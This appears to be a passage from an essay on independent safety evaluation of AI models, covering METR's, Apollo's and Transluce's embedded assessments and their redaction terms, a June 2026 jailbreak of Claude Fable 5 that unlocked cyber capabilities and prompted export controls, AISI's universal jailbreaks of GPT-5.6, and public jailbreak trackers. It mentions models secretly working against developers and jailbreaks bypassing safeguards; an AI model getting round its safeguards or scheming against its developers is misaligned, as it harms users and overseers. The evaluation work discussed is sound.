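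METR's first major report from inside Anthropic shows how much a right to redact can matter. Between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this evidence could help other developers progress faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that they depended on redacted evidence, and list important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning.

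OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Two of them have published detailed terms:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
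| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Anything learned from talking to employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
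| What the assessor may disclose about the limits | How redactions or a refusal to confirm something affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's own statement of its terms, and Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training and report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

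OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is reasonable for a dangerous flaw. But a three-month delay might have held back a result for GPT-5.6 until shortly before GPT-6.2 came out.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like".

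Others doubt whether the evaluators are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May 2026 it found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence from after the model's release. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning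 threshold. It covered models from 15 July and appeared on 5 November, so even evaluators with privileged access can take months to publish.

These projects set useful precedents, though none of them tests whether larger models are harder to attack. Apollo Research, for example, will get copies of models saved during training. Copies from before and after safety training would help researchers separate the effect of size from that of safety training in closed models.

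The collaborators in a joint study should also agree on redactions before they have any results. A company can reasonably keep model sizes, training methods and working attacks confidential. But if it could choose which results to withhold after seeing them, readers would not know whether the published ones were typical. The company should therefore agree that the arbiter may publish the slopes and verdicts whatever they turn out to be.

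### When a jailbreak has consequences

In June 2026 a reported jailbreak led to government action within days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak that gave users access to restricted cyber capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its underlying model, Mythos 5. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not verify its users' nationalities.

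Four weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6, with a technical report that summarised tests by AISI. The institute had found universal jailbreaks that let the model look for vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them. Finding them often took only hours, though OpenAI had given the testers access that ordinary users don't have. OpenAI said it had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Kahn reports that the jailbreaks AISI found appeared similar to the one that had led to the controls on Fable 5.

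Experts disagreed about how much such findings matter. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace said people should treat them as neither catastrophic nor irrelevant. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security firm AISLE, pointed out that a fix for one attack does not protect against the whole category.

After these events, companies have a strong reason to care about how a test defines failure. AISI had already found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a government that restricted any model with one could have restricted them all. A rule based on the resources an attack requires could distinguish between models, but companies would then argue about which attackers to consider. A developer might say that a jailbreak found with privileged access shows little about ordinary attackers, and a critic might reply that determined attackers will eventually find it too. Both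 arguments are sensible, but each side is likely to use the one that suits it.

### Unequal standards of proof

Philip Tetlock, who helped found the Adversarial Collaboration Project, has long promoted joint studies by opponents but is less sure that they work when policy stakes are high. In Berger (2022), *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off*, he worries about parties who think wrongly accepting a claim is worse than wrongly rejecting it, or the reverse, and who change their standards when convenient. He calls this a moral commitment rather than a scientific one, and is "not sure how you move through that".

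A safety researcher may demand very strong evidence that scale makes models safer, because a mistake could leave dangerous models unprotected. A company may demand equally strong evidence that scale doesn't make them safer, because extra safeguards cost money and annoy users.

One reply is to separate what people believe from what they do. Different costs can justify different decisions without distorting anyone's reading of the evidence. Let H be the harm from relying on scale when the claim is false, and W the waste from ignoring scale when the claim is true. It makes sense to rely on scale only if:

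probability that the claim is true > H ÷ (H + W)

An official who thinks H is nine times as large as W has a threshold of 90%, and a company that thinks they are equal has a threshold of 50%. Suppose both read a study and conclude that the claim is 75% likely to be true. The official will insist on more safeguards and the company will not, although they agree about the evidence. If each side records its probabilities separately from its threshold before the test, others can see which of the two they disagree about.

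Another reply is to have people judge a study before they know its result, as reviewers of a Registered Report do. Cory Clark, who leads the Adversarial Collaboration Project, describes a joint experiment on whether people evaluate evidence fairly. Participants could tell strong evidence from weak even when they didn't want to believe it, but they rated unwelcome evidence as lower in quality.

The test has to be fair to both sides. In the hypothetical study, the optimists would get a favourable verdict on the size claim about 95% of the time if their prediction was right, but the sceptics would get one only about 75% of the time if theirs was. The sceptics could reasonably object before signing. Using twelve families instead of six would raise their figure above 95% too.

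These measures can't force anyone to accept the result. Tetlock thinks a powerful central authority would ideally press the parties to be reasonable, while Clark has mostly relied on gentle persuasion. The arbiter of a robustness study would have little power over a company that can withdraw its model. A government or funder could give the arbiter more power by making access or money conditional on following the registered plan.

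### Would public trackers be enough?

Ongoing public testing is already fast and fairly cheap. Gray Swan runs its benchmarks on new releases and has held 19 public contests since September 2024, covering 147 models and 8.5 million conversations. It has paid just over $1 million in prizes, or about 12 cents per conversation. It keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, and lets anyone reuse its charts and their data.

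Trackers are well suited to the capability claim because it is about released models, but they need many models to detect a weak relationship. If the true correlation between capability and attack success is −0.31, the 54 models in Gray Swan's misuse tests give about a 63% chance of detecting it, provided the models are independent. If models from the same company are as similar as the earlier example assumed, the chance falls to about 31%.

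More models would not solve the other problem, which is that trackers compare finished products. The size and training claims need a controlled comparison.

Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside auditors may have little to check, because companies do not usually make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly verify or falsify. A joint protocol would supply such a claim for robustness, with a threshold that both sides agreed on before seeing the data.

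The two approaches can work together. Optimists and sceptics could register predictions for each new model before a tracker publishes its results, basing them on the model's benchmark scores and its developer's previous record. Gray Swan published five reports in nine days in mid-November, which would have tested five such predictions. A controlled study on open-weight models could run more slowly alongside, and both sides could use its slopes to improve their next predictions.
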